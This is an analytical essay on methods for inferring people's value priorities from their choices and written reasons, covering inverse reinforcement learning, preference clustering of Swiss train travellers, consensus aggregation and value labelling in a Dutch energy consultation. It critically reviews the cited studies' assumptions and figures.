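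Wrong weights do no harm while the driver stays on the same roads, but they matter when conditions change. Suppose a new road scores 0.3 higher than the old one on efficiency, 1.0 lower on sustainability, and the same on comfort. The driver in the top row would take it because she doesn't care about fuel. With the learned weights, the gain of 0.134 (0.447 × 0.3) is smaller than the loss of 0.148 (0.148 × 1.0), so a route planner would keep her on the old road.

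A designer could fix this by observing drivers on roads where speed and fuel economy conflict, or by asking each driver one question about such a road. Asking would take less work, but someone has to notice that the question is needed, and they could not tell this from accurate predictions of everyday routes.

Inverse reinforcement learning has this problem in a more general form. In the route setting, we can assign every junction an arbitrary number, then change the driver's reward for each segment by adding the number at its end and subtracting the number at its start. Over a whole trip, the added numbers cancel except those for the origin and the destination, which are the same for every route, so the best route stays the same even though the segment rewards have changed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that this kind of ambiguity remains however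 much behaviour an observer records, even if the observer knows how the person chooses. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists and computer scientists who study the problem get around it by adding different assumptions, because they have different goals.

The experts' comparisons add work, but they also ground the values, which leaves far fewer ways to explain the same trips. With fixed scores for each value, only three weights have to be learned from behaviour, instead of a separate reward for each of the 714 segments.

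### Preferences or mistakes?

The highway driver may want to save time and mistakenly believe that the highway is quicker, or she may have taken it once and never reconsidered. In both cases, the fitted weights would indicate a concern for fuel that she doesn't have.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observation alone, however extensive, cannot settle such questions. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

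Applied to the driver, this allows explanations such as the following:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time and fuel, with weights of 2 and 1 | Takes the road with the best total |
| To waste time and fuel, with weights of −2 and −1 | Takes the road with the worst total |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of roads |
| To take exactly the roads that she takes | Takes the road that she wants |

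All four fit her behaviour on every road, so this problem is worse than correlated values, which an observer can separate by watching her in enough different places.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the last three explanations, even though most people would dismiss them as needlessly strange. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The last two rows are close to the shortest possible because they copy the behaviour directly, while a realistic account of a person's wants and biases needs a lot of detail. The second row differs from the first only by two minus signs, so choosing the shortest program doesn't distinguish a person's wants from their opposite. A machine that settled on the second row would look for the slowest and most wasteful roads.

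The claim about realistic accounts is open to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. If brains contain something like wants and planning, the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might contain them too. Physicists also find simplicity useful, even though one could invent a rival to any theory in physics by starting with an empty universe and adding a "law" that lists every event. These points weaken the case for the last two rows of the table somewhat, but they do little to rule out the minus signs, since the reversed explanation is almost exactly as simple as the original.

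Assuming that people generally pursue what they want does exclude the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and stress that observation alone cannot supply them. They do not regard the problem as hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions, which a machine could also use. But these assumptions are not entirely universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

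Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make strong assumptions of this kind. In their model, every weight is positive or zero, people choose rationally according to their values, and other considerations only break ties. These assumptions rule out the strange explanations but still allow ordinary errors, such as inferring that the driver who sticks to the highway out of habit cares about fuel.

Researchers may be able to learn how people make mistakes instead of assuming they make none. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that learned a model of behaviour from cases in which the reward was already known. For the route planner, researchers could pay participants to reach a destination in a simulator as fast as possible. Since the participants' goal is known, any slow route is a planning error. The researchers could then allow for similar errors when they interpret real trips.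 This method needs more human work and assumes that people make the same errors with their own goals as with goals set by someone else.

A program that only predicts which road the driver will take doesn't have to separate her wants from her mistakes. But a route planner meant to improve on her choices has to separate them, or it will repeat the mistakes. It also has to separate them to advise her in a city where her habits are of no use.

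Liscio and colleagues had already discussed this difficulty in 2023, in the paper that criticised workshops for depending on moderators. They noted that critics of inverse reinforcement learning consider it infeasible to estimate a person's rationality and value priorities at the same time. They proposed combining people's actions with their stated reasons for them, and helping people reflect on the results. This approach brings back some of the guidance that learning from behaviour was meant to replace.

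### The expert hours that remain

Once the scores exist, adding another driver only requires recording her trips and running the software. Most of the human work comes earlier. Someone has to choose the values, describe the setting as a set of states and actions, and find experts to make the comparisons.

The two values in Firefighters required 20,000 comparisons. At an assumed 30 seconds each, experts would need about 167 hours. Roadworld's three values required 21,000 comparisons, or 175 hours. Divided among everyone whose behaviour the scores help to interpret, this comes to about ten minutes of expert time per person with 1,000 users, and about 0.6 seconds with a million.

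However, each new context needs new comparisons. At thirty seconds per comparison, a hundred settings as demanding as Firefighters would take almost 17,000 hours. Thirty seconds may also be too short, since most Firefighters comparisons involve two sequences of 50 actions each. At two minutes per comparison, a single setting would take 667 hours.

Experts might need far fewer comparisons than this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's score is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to learn it. Roadworld has three features, so four routes per value would be enough in principle, but designers rarely know whether the score has this form or which routes to choose. The researchers used only one dataset size in each simulation, so their results do not show how many of the comparisons were necessary.

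Ratings could also save time. If an expert rated each of Roadworld's 2,500 sample trajectories once for each value, the 7,500 ratings would take about 63 hours instead of 175. The saving would be small in Firefighters, because its 20,000 comparisons drew on 9,000 different trajectories for each value.

The researchers name the need for human experts as a drawback of preference-based learning, because it limits the amount of real-world training data. They expect data on people's behaviour to be relatively easy to collect, but their alternative to surveys still depends on expert labour. As with a fixed-answer questionnaire, most of the work is in the set-up, so any advantage would have to come from better information rather than fewer hours.

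Experts also have to check the scores. The hand-written rules in the Firefighters simulation appear to contain a mistake. The text describes evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the printed formula lowers the professionalism score of an evacuation by 0.1 when the firefighter knows the building well. If the formula is the one that's wrong, a network trained on comparisons from it would learn the error, and its accuracy would still look excellent because the test uses the same formula.

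In a follow-up paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replaced the graded answers with three simpler ones: the first trajectory is better, the second is better, or they are equal. They also put the questions to the simulated users instead of separate experts. Each user compared 200 pairs for each value and another 200 according to its overall priorities, and half of these answers served as training data. In a smaller version of Firefighters with 15 users, that gave 1,500 training comparisons per value. At 30 seconds per comparison, the training comparisons for both values would take 25 hours.

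An algorithm that used only these answers produced scores that agreed with the users on about 86% of test pairs for each value. Another version, which kept asking the users about new trajectories while it learned how to act, reached 97% agreement for professionalism and 95% for proximity. The gain suggests that a fixed set of comparisons may not be enough and people may have to remain available during training.

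The method did less well in a second simulation, in which a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. Even with the extra questions, agreement was 89% for reaching the destination, 88% for safety and 75% for comfort.

If real users had to answer the questions, the work would again grow with the number of people. Each user in the car simulation supplied 400 training answers before the extra questions began, which would take a person more than three hours. Designers could ask only a sample of users what the values mean, since the method assumes that everyone understands them in roughly the same way. They would still need 100 answers about overall priorities from each other user, which would take about 50 minutes, unless they could infer those priorities from recorded behaviour.

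## Can a few group profiles represent many people?

A new driver might not have to answer 100 questions about her priorities if drivers who make similar choices have already answered them. Software can group people by their choices and fit one set of weights, or profile, to each group. Each member then supplies only a small part of the data, but the group's weights are only an estimate of that person's own.

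### Why pooled choices go further

Nine choices from one person are usually too few to determine how much that person weights each of three values, but forty people who share a profile together supply 360 choices.

Once the profiles exist, a newcomer's choices only have to show which group suits her. Suppose two profiles disagree on 43% of choices, and people follow their own profile 85% of the time. About four of her nine choices would then help tell the groups apart, and those four would put her in the right group about 94% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

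### Assign, refit, repeat

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published a grouping method of this kind in 2025. It learns one grounding for the whole society and a separate set of weights for each group. The core of the algorithm is a short cycle:

1. Start with arbitrary weights for each group.
2. Assign each person to the group whose weights match most of that person's choices.
3. Refit each group's weights to its members' choices, and adjust the grounding.
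4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This cycle can settle on a poor grouping if it starts from a poor one. The software therefore keeps several candidate solutions, sometimes adds or removes a group or slightly changes the weights at random, and continues more often from the better candidates.

Adding groups tends to improve the fit, up to the point where everyone has a group of their own and nothing has been saved. The researchers therefore balance two measures. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that the group's profile matches, averaged over everyone. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar profiles disagree. The overall score is

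score = conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness)

If two profiles are near duplicates, conciseness is close to zero, and so is the score, however well the profiles fit.

### Three groups of train travellers

The researchers tested the method on an older Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train connections nine times, making 3,492 choices. The connections differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. One profile for everyone matched 80.7% of choices on average, two profiles matched 81.5%, and three matched 84.5%.

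Using two groups gave the best overall score, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because two hardly improved on one. The algorithm always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, so in practice they chose the number. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Group | Members | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
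| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

The survey also recorded why people were travelling, but the algorithm did not use this information. In the time group, 23% were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the cost group, 16% were shopping, compared with 8% overall, and its members had lower incomes and fewer cars. The researchers conclude that business travellers typically put time first and shoppers prefer cheaper trains.

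The evidence about business travellers is much stronger than the evidence about shoppers. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, which is about 20 people where one would expect eight. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, which is six people where one would expect three, and about three quarters of all shoppers were in the comfort group. The pattern was consistent across the ten runs, but every run used the same 388 travellers.

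### How much of the fit comes from the groups?

The researchers wrote the groundings by rule, without asking the travellers which connection was more comfortable. A shorter trip counted as more time-efficient, a lower price as more cost-efficient, and a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28% of cases, one connection had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, so the rule left the comfort ranking to the model.

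When there was only one profile, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the model exploited the free cases, which would mean that "comfort" partly stood for whatever people had chosen. But the free cases can't fully explain how the profile matched 80.7% of all cases. Even if it matched every free case, it must also have matched about 73% of the others.

The paper's supplement helps separate the effect of the groups from that of the groundings. When the researchers first learned the groundings from the rules and then fitted one set of weights, the match was 75.0%. Learning both together raised it to 80.7%. This 5.7-point gain is larger than the 3.8-point gain from replacing one profile with three.

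A single network that did not use values matched about 96% of all the travellers' choices. The researchers infer that people's choices are too complex to describe with a weighted sum of a few simple values. Because the network applied the same preferences to everybody, the result also suggests that differences between travellers are not the main reason the profiles fail to match some choices. But the paper does not describe setting any choices aside for testing, so the network may have memorised some of them. The 84.5% match for three groups may also overstate how well the profiles would predict new choices.

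The groups changed when the algorithm enforced the rules less strictly. In that version, 166 travellers split their weight about evenly between cost and comfort, 149 cared mostly about comfort and 73 almost only about cost. No group put time first. I would therefore treat the three groups as a useful summary of one model, not as three kinds of people in Switzerland.

### Grouping people by how they want a machine to act

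In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions, using the smaller firefighter simulation and the car simulation described in the previous section. Each group gets its own policy for choosing actions as well as a set of weights.

The algorithm first forms groups from a fixed set of comparisons. It then keeps collecting users' answers about new sequences while it learns how to act, and uses those answers to revise the groups, groundings and policies.

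The researchers compared this version with their 2025 clustering method, which asks no further questions, and with PbMORL, an existing method that asks questions as it learns but does not form groups. To form groups for PbMORL, they spread candidate weights evenly and assigned each user to the best match.

| Method | Firefighter choices matched | Car choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 clustering, no further questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
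| PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The 15 simulated firefighter users had five value systems between them, and the new method usually found four groups. The 28 car users had 14 value systems, which the method compressed into four to six groups while still matching 91% of choices. The researchers suspect that in these simulations, especially the firefighter one, different weights often lead to very similar preferences. If so, users can be grouped with little loss of accuracy, and a test with users who disagreed more would be harder.

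The firefighter results also show that a high match rate does not guarantee good behaviour. The 2025 method matched 91.5% of choices, but the policies trained on its scores performed badly. They scored 0 on a measure of how well a set of policies covers the achievable trade-offs between the two values. The new method's group policies scored 38.8, and a third baseline, trained on the true scores, scored 40.5.

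Real users could not give as many answers as this improvement required. According to the published settings, the firefighter version runs for 200,000 steps and stops every 500 steps to have 11 of the 15 users each compare 300 pairs of sequences, once on each of the two values and once overall. Over 400 rounds, each user would give an average of 264,000 answers, which would take about 2,200 hours at 30 seconds per answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider the feedback they ask for less demanding than PbMORL's because users answer only for themselves, but they accept that real applications will need fewer questions.

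A new user has to supply enough comparisons for the software to choose a group. The researchers say that this takes more data than representing each user by a learned list of numbers, but they give no figure. Their firefighter version assigned existing users to groups using the 100 training answers about overall priorities and up to 50 later ones. A newcomer would need about 75 minutes to give that many answers, so assigning her to a group would save little time over learning her weights directly. If the groups were as distinct as the train profiles, far fewer answers might be enough.

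### When the average profile fits nobody

Some decisions need a single set of priorities, and the obvious way to get one is to average people's priorities. In an invented example, two commuters judge three trains by speed and cheapness, each scored out of 10. The first gives speed a weight of 0.9 and cheapness 0.1, and the second reverses these weights. In their average profile, both weights are 0.5.

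| Train | Speed | Cheapness | First commuter | Second commuter | Average profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Slow train | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Semi-fast | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The semi-fast train scores highest under the average profile, but it is neither commuter's first choice. A personal route planner that used this profile would recommend the wrong train to both of them. But if the railway can run only one train, the semi-fast is a reasonable compromise. When everyone shares the same grounding, the option that scores highest under the average weights always has the highest total score across the group.

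Averaging fails even for shared decisions when people mean different things by a value. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) imagine two people who both rank security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. The consensus would also rank security first, but define it in a way that neither accepts. If each person scores the law they favor +1 for security and the other law −1, both laws average zero. Security then has no effect on the choice, which depends only on values that both people consider less important.

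### From the majority to the worst-off person

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, introduced a method for computing a consensus under different ethical principles. The fuller account is by Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*. Their method combines people's interpretations of the values first and their priorities second. In both steps it looks for the consensus that minimises a distance:

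distance = (sum of |person's judgement − consensus|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sum covers all people and all judgements, and an optional factor gives some people more influence. A higher p makes large disagreements count for more. At p = 1 the result is the utilitarian consensus described earlier, and as p approaches infinity it becomes the egalitarian one.

Suppose four residents give the landscape a weight of 0.2 in energy decisions, and a fifth gives it 0.8.

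| Principle | Consensus weight | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (majority) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| p = 2 (ordinary average) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| p = ∞ (worst-off person) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

At p = 1, the fifth resident has no influence on the result. At p = ∞, she has as much influence as the other four together, and all five are equally far from the consensus. Software can calculate every row without a moderator, but someone has to make the political choice of which p to use.

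The same trade-off appears in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026), which calculates how far each decision-maker's preferences must shift before they all rank the same option first. Minimising the total shift can require a few people to make most of the change, while minimising the largest individual shift spreads the change more evenly.

Protecting the worst-off person makes the consensus sensitive to errors, because the most distant person may be distant by mistake. If the fifth resident had clicked the wrong box, or the software had misread her choices, that error would move the p = ∞ consensus from 0.2 to 0.5 but leave the p = 1 consensus unchanged.

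Abia and colleagues object that this method's developers made it practical to compute without studying its formal properties. Lera-Leri and colleagues point to earlier studies of the distance formula, which examined properties such as anonymity (the result doesn't depend on who holds which opinion). Those studies do not show whether the method still has such properties when it combines interpretations as well as priorities, the case in which the gun-law problem arises.

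### Several agreements instead of one

Liscio and colleagues warned in 2023 that people may cluster around different consensuses, and that a single consensus might represent no individual. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues respond in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) with a method that allows several agreements and lets people refuse to join.

Each participant has a table of judgements about how well each option serves each value, a set of weights, and separate limits on how far they will compromise on the judgements and on the weights. The software links two people if their positions are close enough for both of them. At each step, each person's position moves a little towards those of the people they are linked to, but is also pulled back towards where it started. The software then cuts links between people who are too far apart and adds links between people who have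 come close. Those who remain connected end up with a common value system.

The pull is stronger on values that matter more to a person. In the paper's example, two friends both rate a private car at 3 out of 7 for safety, but the first gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.3. Moving that rating by one point counts about three times as much for the first friend (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25, compared with 1 ÷ 0.7² = 2.04).

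The researchers applied the method to value systems that others had estimated for 876 participants in a Dutch energy consultation. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. When there were eight groups, the policy of becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider ranked first of six in one group's agreement and last in another's, a conflict that a single consensus would have hidden.

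They also grouped 36 countries from the European Values Study, a survey of values across Europe, and got separate results with 11 groups, two groups and one group. These groups are further removed from individuals because each country's value system already summarises its population. In the two-group result, the more religious countries also appear to judge divorce more favourably than the others. This is so unexpected that the labels may be the wrong way round.

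Participants' agreements were closer to their own value systems than the single consensus from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. However, eight agreements will almost always fit people better than one, so this comparison is weak evidence of which method is better at finding a compromise.

The right to refuse is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers set the limits themselves, using the distances between participants, and applied the same limits to everyone. Setting real limits would require asking people how far they would move on an abstract scale, which is hard to answer without help. The published rule for cutting links also checks how far apart two people are now, not how far each has moved from their original position, so a person could drift past their own limit in small steps.

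### Who loses out when people share a profile?

Clustering can lose small groups because it optimizes the average fit. The 38 cost-conscious train travellers were about 10% of the sample. If merging them with another group had cut their match from 82% to 50%, the level of chance, the overall match would have dropped by only about three points. A designer who looked only at the average might accept that drop in exchange for a simpler model. Publishing the match for the worst-served tenth of people would expose the problem and take almost no extra work.

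Allowing several agreements protects minorities only if the decision can differ between groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, if each area has a large majority from one group. Someone who forms a group of one keeps her own value system, but still has to live with whatever the municipality builds. If the municipality can choose only one policy, it still has to combine the eight agreements.

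Profiles can also help people who are left out of the usual process. Abia and colleagues note that about 138,000 people, roughly 6.5% of the population, took part in Paris's participatory budget in 2023, and that participants in such schemes may be wealthier than average. In work they cite, combining the votes with a value system for the whole society produced budgets that largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. This works only if the value system comes from a representative sample, because a profile built from the participants' own answers would repeat the bias.

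People whose priorities change with context pose a different problem. Liscio, in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, proposes that people construct their value preferences as they decide. If he is right, a permanent group label is a mistake even for someone who fits the group perfectly today. The Swiss data cannot rule this out, because each traveller had the same trip purpose for all nine choices. The time group may consist of people who are always in a hurry, or of people who happened to be making urgent trips.

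As a next step, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest choosing between value systems under identifiable conditions. For example, a route planner could choose among the three train profiles by asking only for the purpose of each trip. The question would take seconds to answer, but the planner would often choose the wrong profile. Of about 37 business travellers in the Swiss sample, only 20 were in the time group, and most of the rest were in the comfort group. The planner would do better to use the purpose for a first guess and switch profiles if the traveller's next few choices don't fit.

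## Do people's written reasons improve the estimates?

A traveller who picks a direct train may want comfort, or may fear missing a connection and arriving late. The homeowner with solar panels, mentioned earlier, may have wanted sustainability, savings or both. Their choices alone don't establish their priorities, but a sentence of explanation might. Participants can write that sentence without an interviewer, but a person or program then has to work out which values it expresses.

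### Do the values behind a choice appear in the reason?

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something treat considerations about it as reasons for acting. Siebert and colleagues conclude that if a person weighed her values before choosing, those values should appear in the reason she gives.

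Their example is Alice, who values online privacy. She will probably mention privacy when friends discuss careless use of social media. She may still post a photo from her conference talk, because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. But if she never considers privacy when deciding what to do, she probably doesn't value it.

The premise supports the inference that a value missing from the written reason did not guide the choice. It does not guarantee that a value a person mentions did guide the choice, because people often decide first and find a respectable reason afterwards. In an extended version of the study, Liscio and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices rest on intuition rather than deliberation. They reply that they are not modelling how people make moral decisions, and that they treat valuing as deliberation to support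 public participation and make it more legitimate.

That reply is fair for a municipality, which may want to know what residents are prepared to defend in public, regardless of what first motivated them. It is much less helpful for a route planner. If a driver says she takes the highway to save fuel but really wants to avoid cyclists, a planner that relies on her explanation will send her down streets that save fuel, even if they are full of cyclists.

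It is also doubtful that a value matters less to someone because they didn't mention it, since people who write one sentence leave out whatever seems obvious to them. In the pilot tests for *Value Faces* (2026), language models rated the values in people's conversations and gave artificially low scores to values that nobody had discussed. Adding a "No data" answer solved this. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a model making the same error with one participant. He had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 on a questionnaire, but the model, which had only chatted with him, gave it a 2.

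### Six energy policies and 3,229 reasons

Siebert and colleagues tested their idea on an online consultation that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in April and May 2020. The organisers had developed six options for energy policy with 45 citizens. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among the options and could then write a reason for each option they gave points to. 876 people wrote 3,229 reasons, an average of 3.7 each. The other 500, more than a third of the participants, wrote none, so a method that depends on reasons can't help with them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues later sorted the same 876 people into groups.

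For *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020), four annotators labelled the participants' reasons. They began without a fixed list and produced 589 labels, which they grouped into 17 values. They added an 18th during three rounds of practice on 300 reasons. Labelling with the finished list took about five hours per 100 participants, or about 65 hours for one annotator to cover all participants. Elsewhere in the thesis, Kaptein gives a rate of four hours per 100 reasons, which would put the total closer to 130 hours.

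Even at the lower rate, labelling the responses of the more than 30,000 participants in the Dutch Covid-19 consultation would take about 1,500 hours. Kaptein therefore regards human labelling as limited in scale. As in OpenAI's consultation, interpretation rather than moderation limits the scale.

The later studies used only values with at least 250 labels. The researchers also dropped "necessity", which had 431 labels, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. The five remaining values (cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination) account for only 47% of all labels. A resident who cared most about sharing costs and benefits fairly, a value with 185 labels, would receive a ranking that omits her main concern.

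### What the points show on their own

To infer values from points, Siebert and colleagues needed a table showing which values each option serves. They counted a value as relevant to an option if annotators had found it in at least 20 of the reasons for that option. Here is the table from the 2024 version, with the points of the paper's example participant. A 1 means the value is relevant to the option.

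| Option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The market decides | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy storage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
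| Become a major energy supplier | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |

Each value's score is the sum of the points for the options it is relevant to. Leadership, for instance, gets 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. This participant's estimated ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination.

The table fixes much of that ranking in advance. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it ranks first or joint first for every participant. Cooperation is relevant to the same three options as leadership and one more, so leadership can never rank above it. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape. Apart from ties, six of the ten comparisons between values have the same result for every participant.

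Points for the first two options also add equally to all five values, so they can't affect the order. Those options received about 51 of the 100 points on average, so about half of participants' points don't help this method rank the values.

A finer table would extract more information from the same choices. Annotators found leadership in 349 of the reasons for letting the municipality lead and in 40 of the reasons for leaving matters to inhabitants, but the table gives leadership a 1 for both options. The "choices alone" baseline that the researchers compare with other methods relies on this fairly coarse table.

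### Using the reasons to correct the table

The simplest alternative ignores the points. It counts how often each value appears in a person's reasons and ranks the values by that count. Three further methods keep the points but adjust the result:

- Tie-breaking changes the order only where two values have equal scores. With points of 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If the participant mentions cooperation in a reason but never mentions leadership, cooperation moves ahead.
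- Putting reasons before choices corrects the table for one person. If she mentions a value in her reason for an option, higher-ranked values that she never mentions no longer count as relevant to that option.
- Comparing reasons across options separates values that the table lumps together. If someone supports the municipality's lead because of leadership and the inhabitants' initiative because of self-determination, each value stops counting for the other option.

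Suppose the participant in the table mentions only the landscape when she explains her points for large-scale generation and for becoming a major supplier. The method that puts reasons before choices then removes cost-effectiveness from both options, so the score for cost-effectiveness falls from 100 to 60. It also removes cooperation from the major-supplier option, so the score for cooperation falls from 80 to 60. Nature and landscape keeps its 70 points and rises from third place to first.

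Liscio and colleagues also combined the three adjustments, starting with the comparison across options and ending with the tie-breaks. They tried the first two steps in both orders and kept the one that matched human judges better. Since they report their results on the same judgements, they may slightly overstate how well the combined method performs.

### Two judges, 122 agreements

To test the rankings, the researchers asked two people already familiar with the consultation and with values to read participants' points and reasons. For a given participant and pair of values, each judge decided which value mattered more to the participant, called them equal, or answered "I do not know". The researchers chose pairs on which the methods disagreed and did not tell the judges how the methods worked.

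The judges made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both judges gave a usable answer for the same pair in 269 cases, but they agreed in only 122 of these (45%). Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.247. The main comparison of methods uses only the 122 cases where they agreed.

On this test, the combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Ranking by reasons alone did nearly as well as the combination, so the points added little to the reasons. Comparing reasons across options, by itself, did slightly worse than choices alone.

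The ratio is less impressive than it sounds. No method can match more than 100% of the judgements, so choices alone matched at most 38%. Random guessing would match about a third, since the judges had three possible answers. Most of the improvement may therefore reflect how little information the coarse table captured from the points.

The ratio is also unstable. In 2022, Siebert and colleagues reported 3.31 instead of 2.64, with the same numbers of judgements and agreements. Their 2022 table counted cooperation as relevant to large-scale generation, although annotators had found it in only 17 reasons, below the threshold of 20. The 2024 table corrects this cell. Other details also changed, so the correction may not explain the whole drop.

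A more basic problem is that the judges read the same reasons that the methods used. A judge who sees a participant write about the landscape will naturally put the landscape first, and the better methods follow the same rule. If the participant was rationalising, the judges and the methods would make the same mistake, and their agreement would still count as a success.

Liscio and colleagues accept that using outside judges limits the validity of the test and say that asking the participants themselves would be most effective. Researchers could also use the existing data to check the estimates without judges, by estimating each person's ranking from five of the options and seeing how well it predicts the points that person gave to the sixth.

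### Leadership comes last, or first

The method a municipality picks could change its policy. Averaged over all participants, leadership shares last place in the ranking from choices but comes first in the ranking from reasons. The combined method puts it in the lower half, not significantly different from the values ranked next to it.

The high position in the reasons may be partly due to the wording of the options. Of the 458 labels for leadership, 76% come from reasons for a single option, "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you". Similarly, 78% of the labels for self-determination come from reasons for "Inhabitants do it themselves". Someone who writes that the municipality should take charge may be expressing a deep conviction or just rephrasing the option.

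The counts per person are also small. The five values received 2,098 labels, or about 2.4 for each person who wrote anything. Ranking five values without ties by counting mentions requires at least ten labels per person (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4). Most rankings from reasons alone must therefore contain ties, and one more remark can move a value from joint last to joint first.

### How differently do people read the same text?

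Readers agree more about what one text expresses than about how its writer ranks values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* and Kaptein's thesis provide figures that can be compared with those for the two judges.

| What readers had to decide | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|
| The main value of a short Russian text | 0.58 |
| The values in a reason from the energy consultation | 0.42 |
| Which of two values matters more to a participant in that consultation | 0.25 |

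For 95% of the Russian texts, at least one of the two readers chose the value that two language models had already agreed on, and for 61% both did. Many disagreements are therefore probably between two plausible readings. In the energy consultation, annotators agreed well about knowledge (0.73) and fairly well about leadership (0.58), but they agreed less about vaguer values, which lowered the average.

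More readers and more training do not remove the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Every rater had completed a short course and passed a test. Two people's ratings of the same post still had an average rank correlation of only 0.20. (This measure is harsh, because most posts express few values and one different rating can reshuffle the whole order.)

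Part of the disagreement came from the raters' own priorities. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A small team of annotators could therefore read its own values into thousands of residents' reasons.

Epstein and colleagues then adapted a language model to individual raters, using each person's answers to 25 extra questions. Its predictions correlated with that person's ratings at 0.33, more strongly than another human's ratings did. But the model predicts what a reader sees in someone else's post, while a municipality wants to know what the writer meant, so the writer is the natural person to ask.

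### Teaching a program to label the reasons

Once annotators have labelled some reasons, a program can learn to label the rest. Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model with 125 million parameters, to recognise the five values. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.64. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances the share of the program's labels that are right against the share of the annotators' labels that it finds, and micro-F1 pools the labels for all values. If the program and the annotators each assigned 100 labels and 64 of them matched, the score would be 0.64.

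The researchers measured how much such errors change the rankings by calculating the distance between rankings based on the program's labels and rankings based on the annotators' labels. Each pair of values in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds 1, so the maximum for five values is 20. The average distance was 1.88, equivalent to reversing about one of the ten pairs. However, the program was trained on these same reasons, so it would probably do worse with new participants.

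For comparison, the same person's rankings from choices and from reasons were 8.0 apart, even with the annotators' labels. With these data, whether one trusts what people chose or what they wrote matters far more than the program's mistakes.

### Whom should the system question first?

When someone's choices don't match her reasons, the program may have mislabelled what she wrote, or her choices and reasons may really conflict. Liscio and colleagues propose asking her. If the labels are wrong, she can correct them, and the program learns from the correction. If they are right, she can reconsider her points or add to her reasons, which would bring in some of the reflection that workshop moderators encourage.

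Such questions take up participants' time and may discourage people from taking part. The researchers therefore suggest starting with the people whose two rankings differ most, because they expect the largest conflicts to reveal the worst mistakes. This is a form of active learning, which trains a program on selected examples to try to reduce the number it needs.

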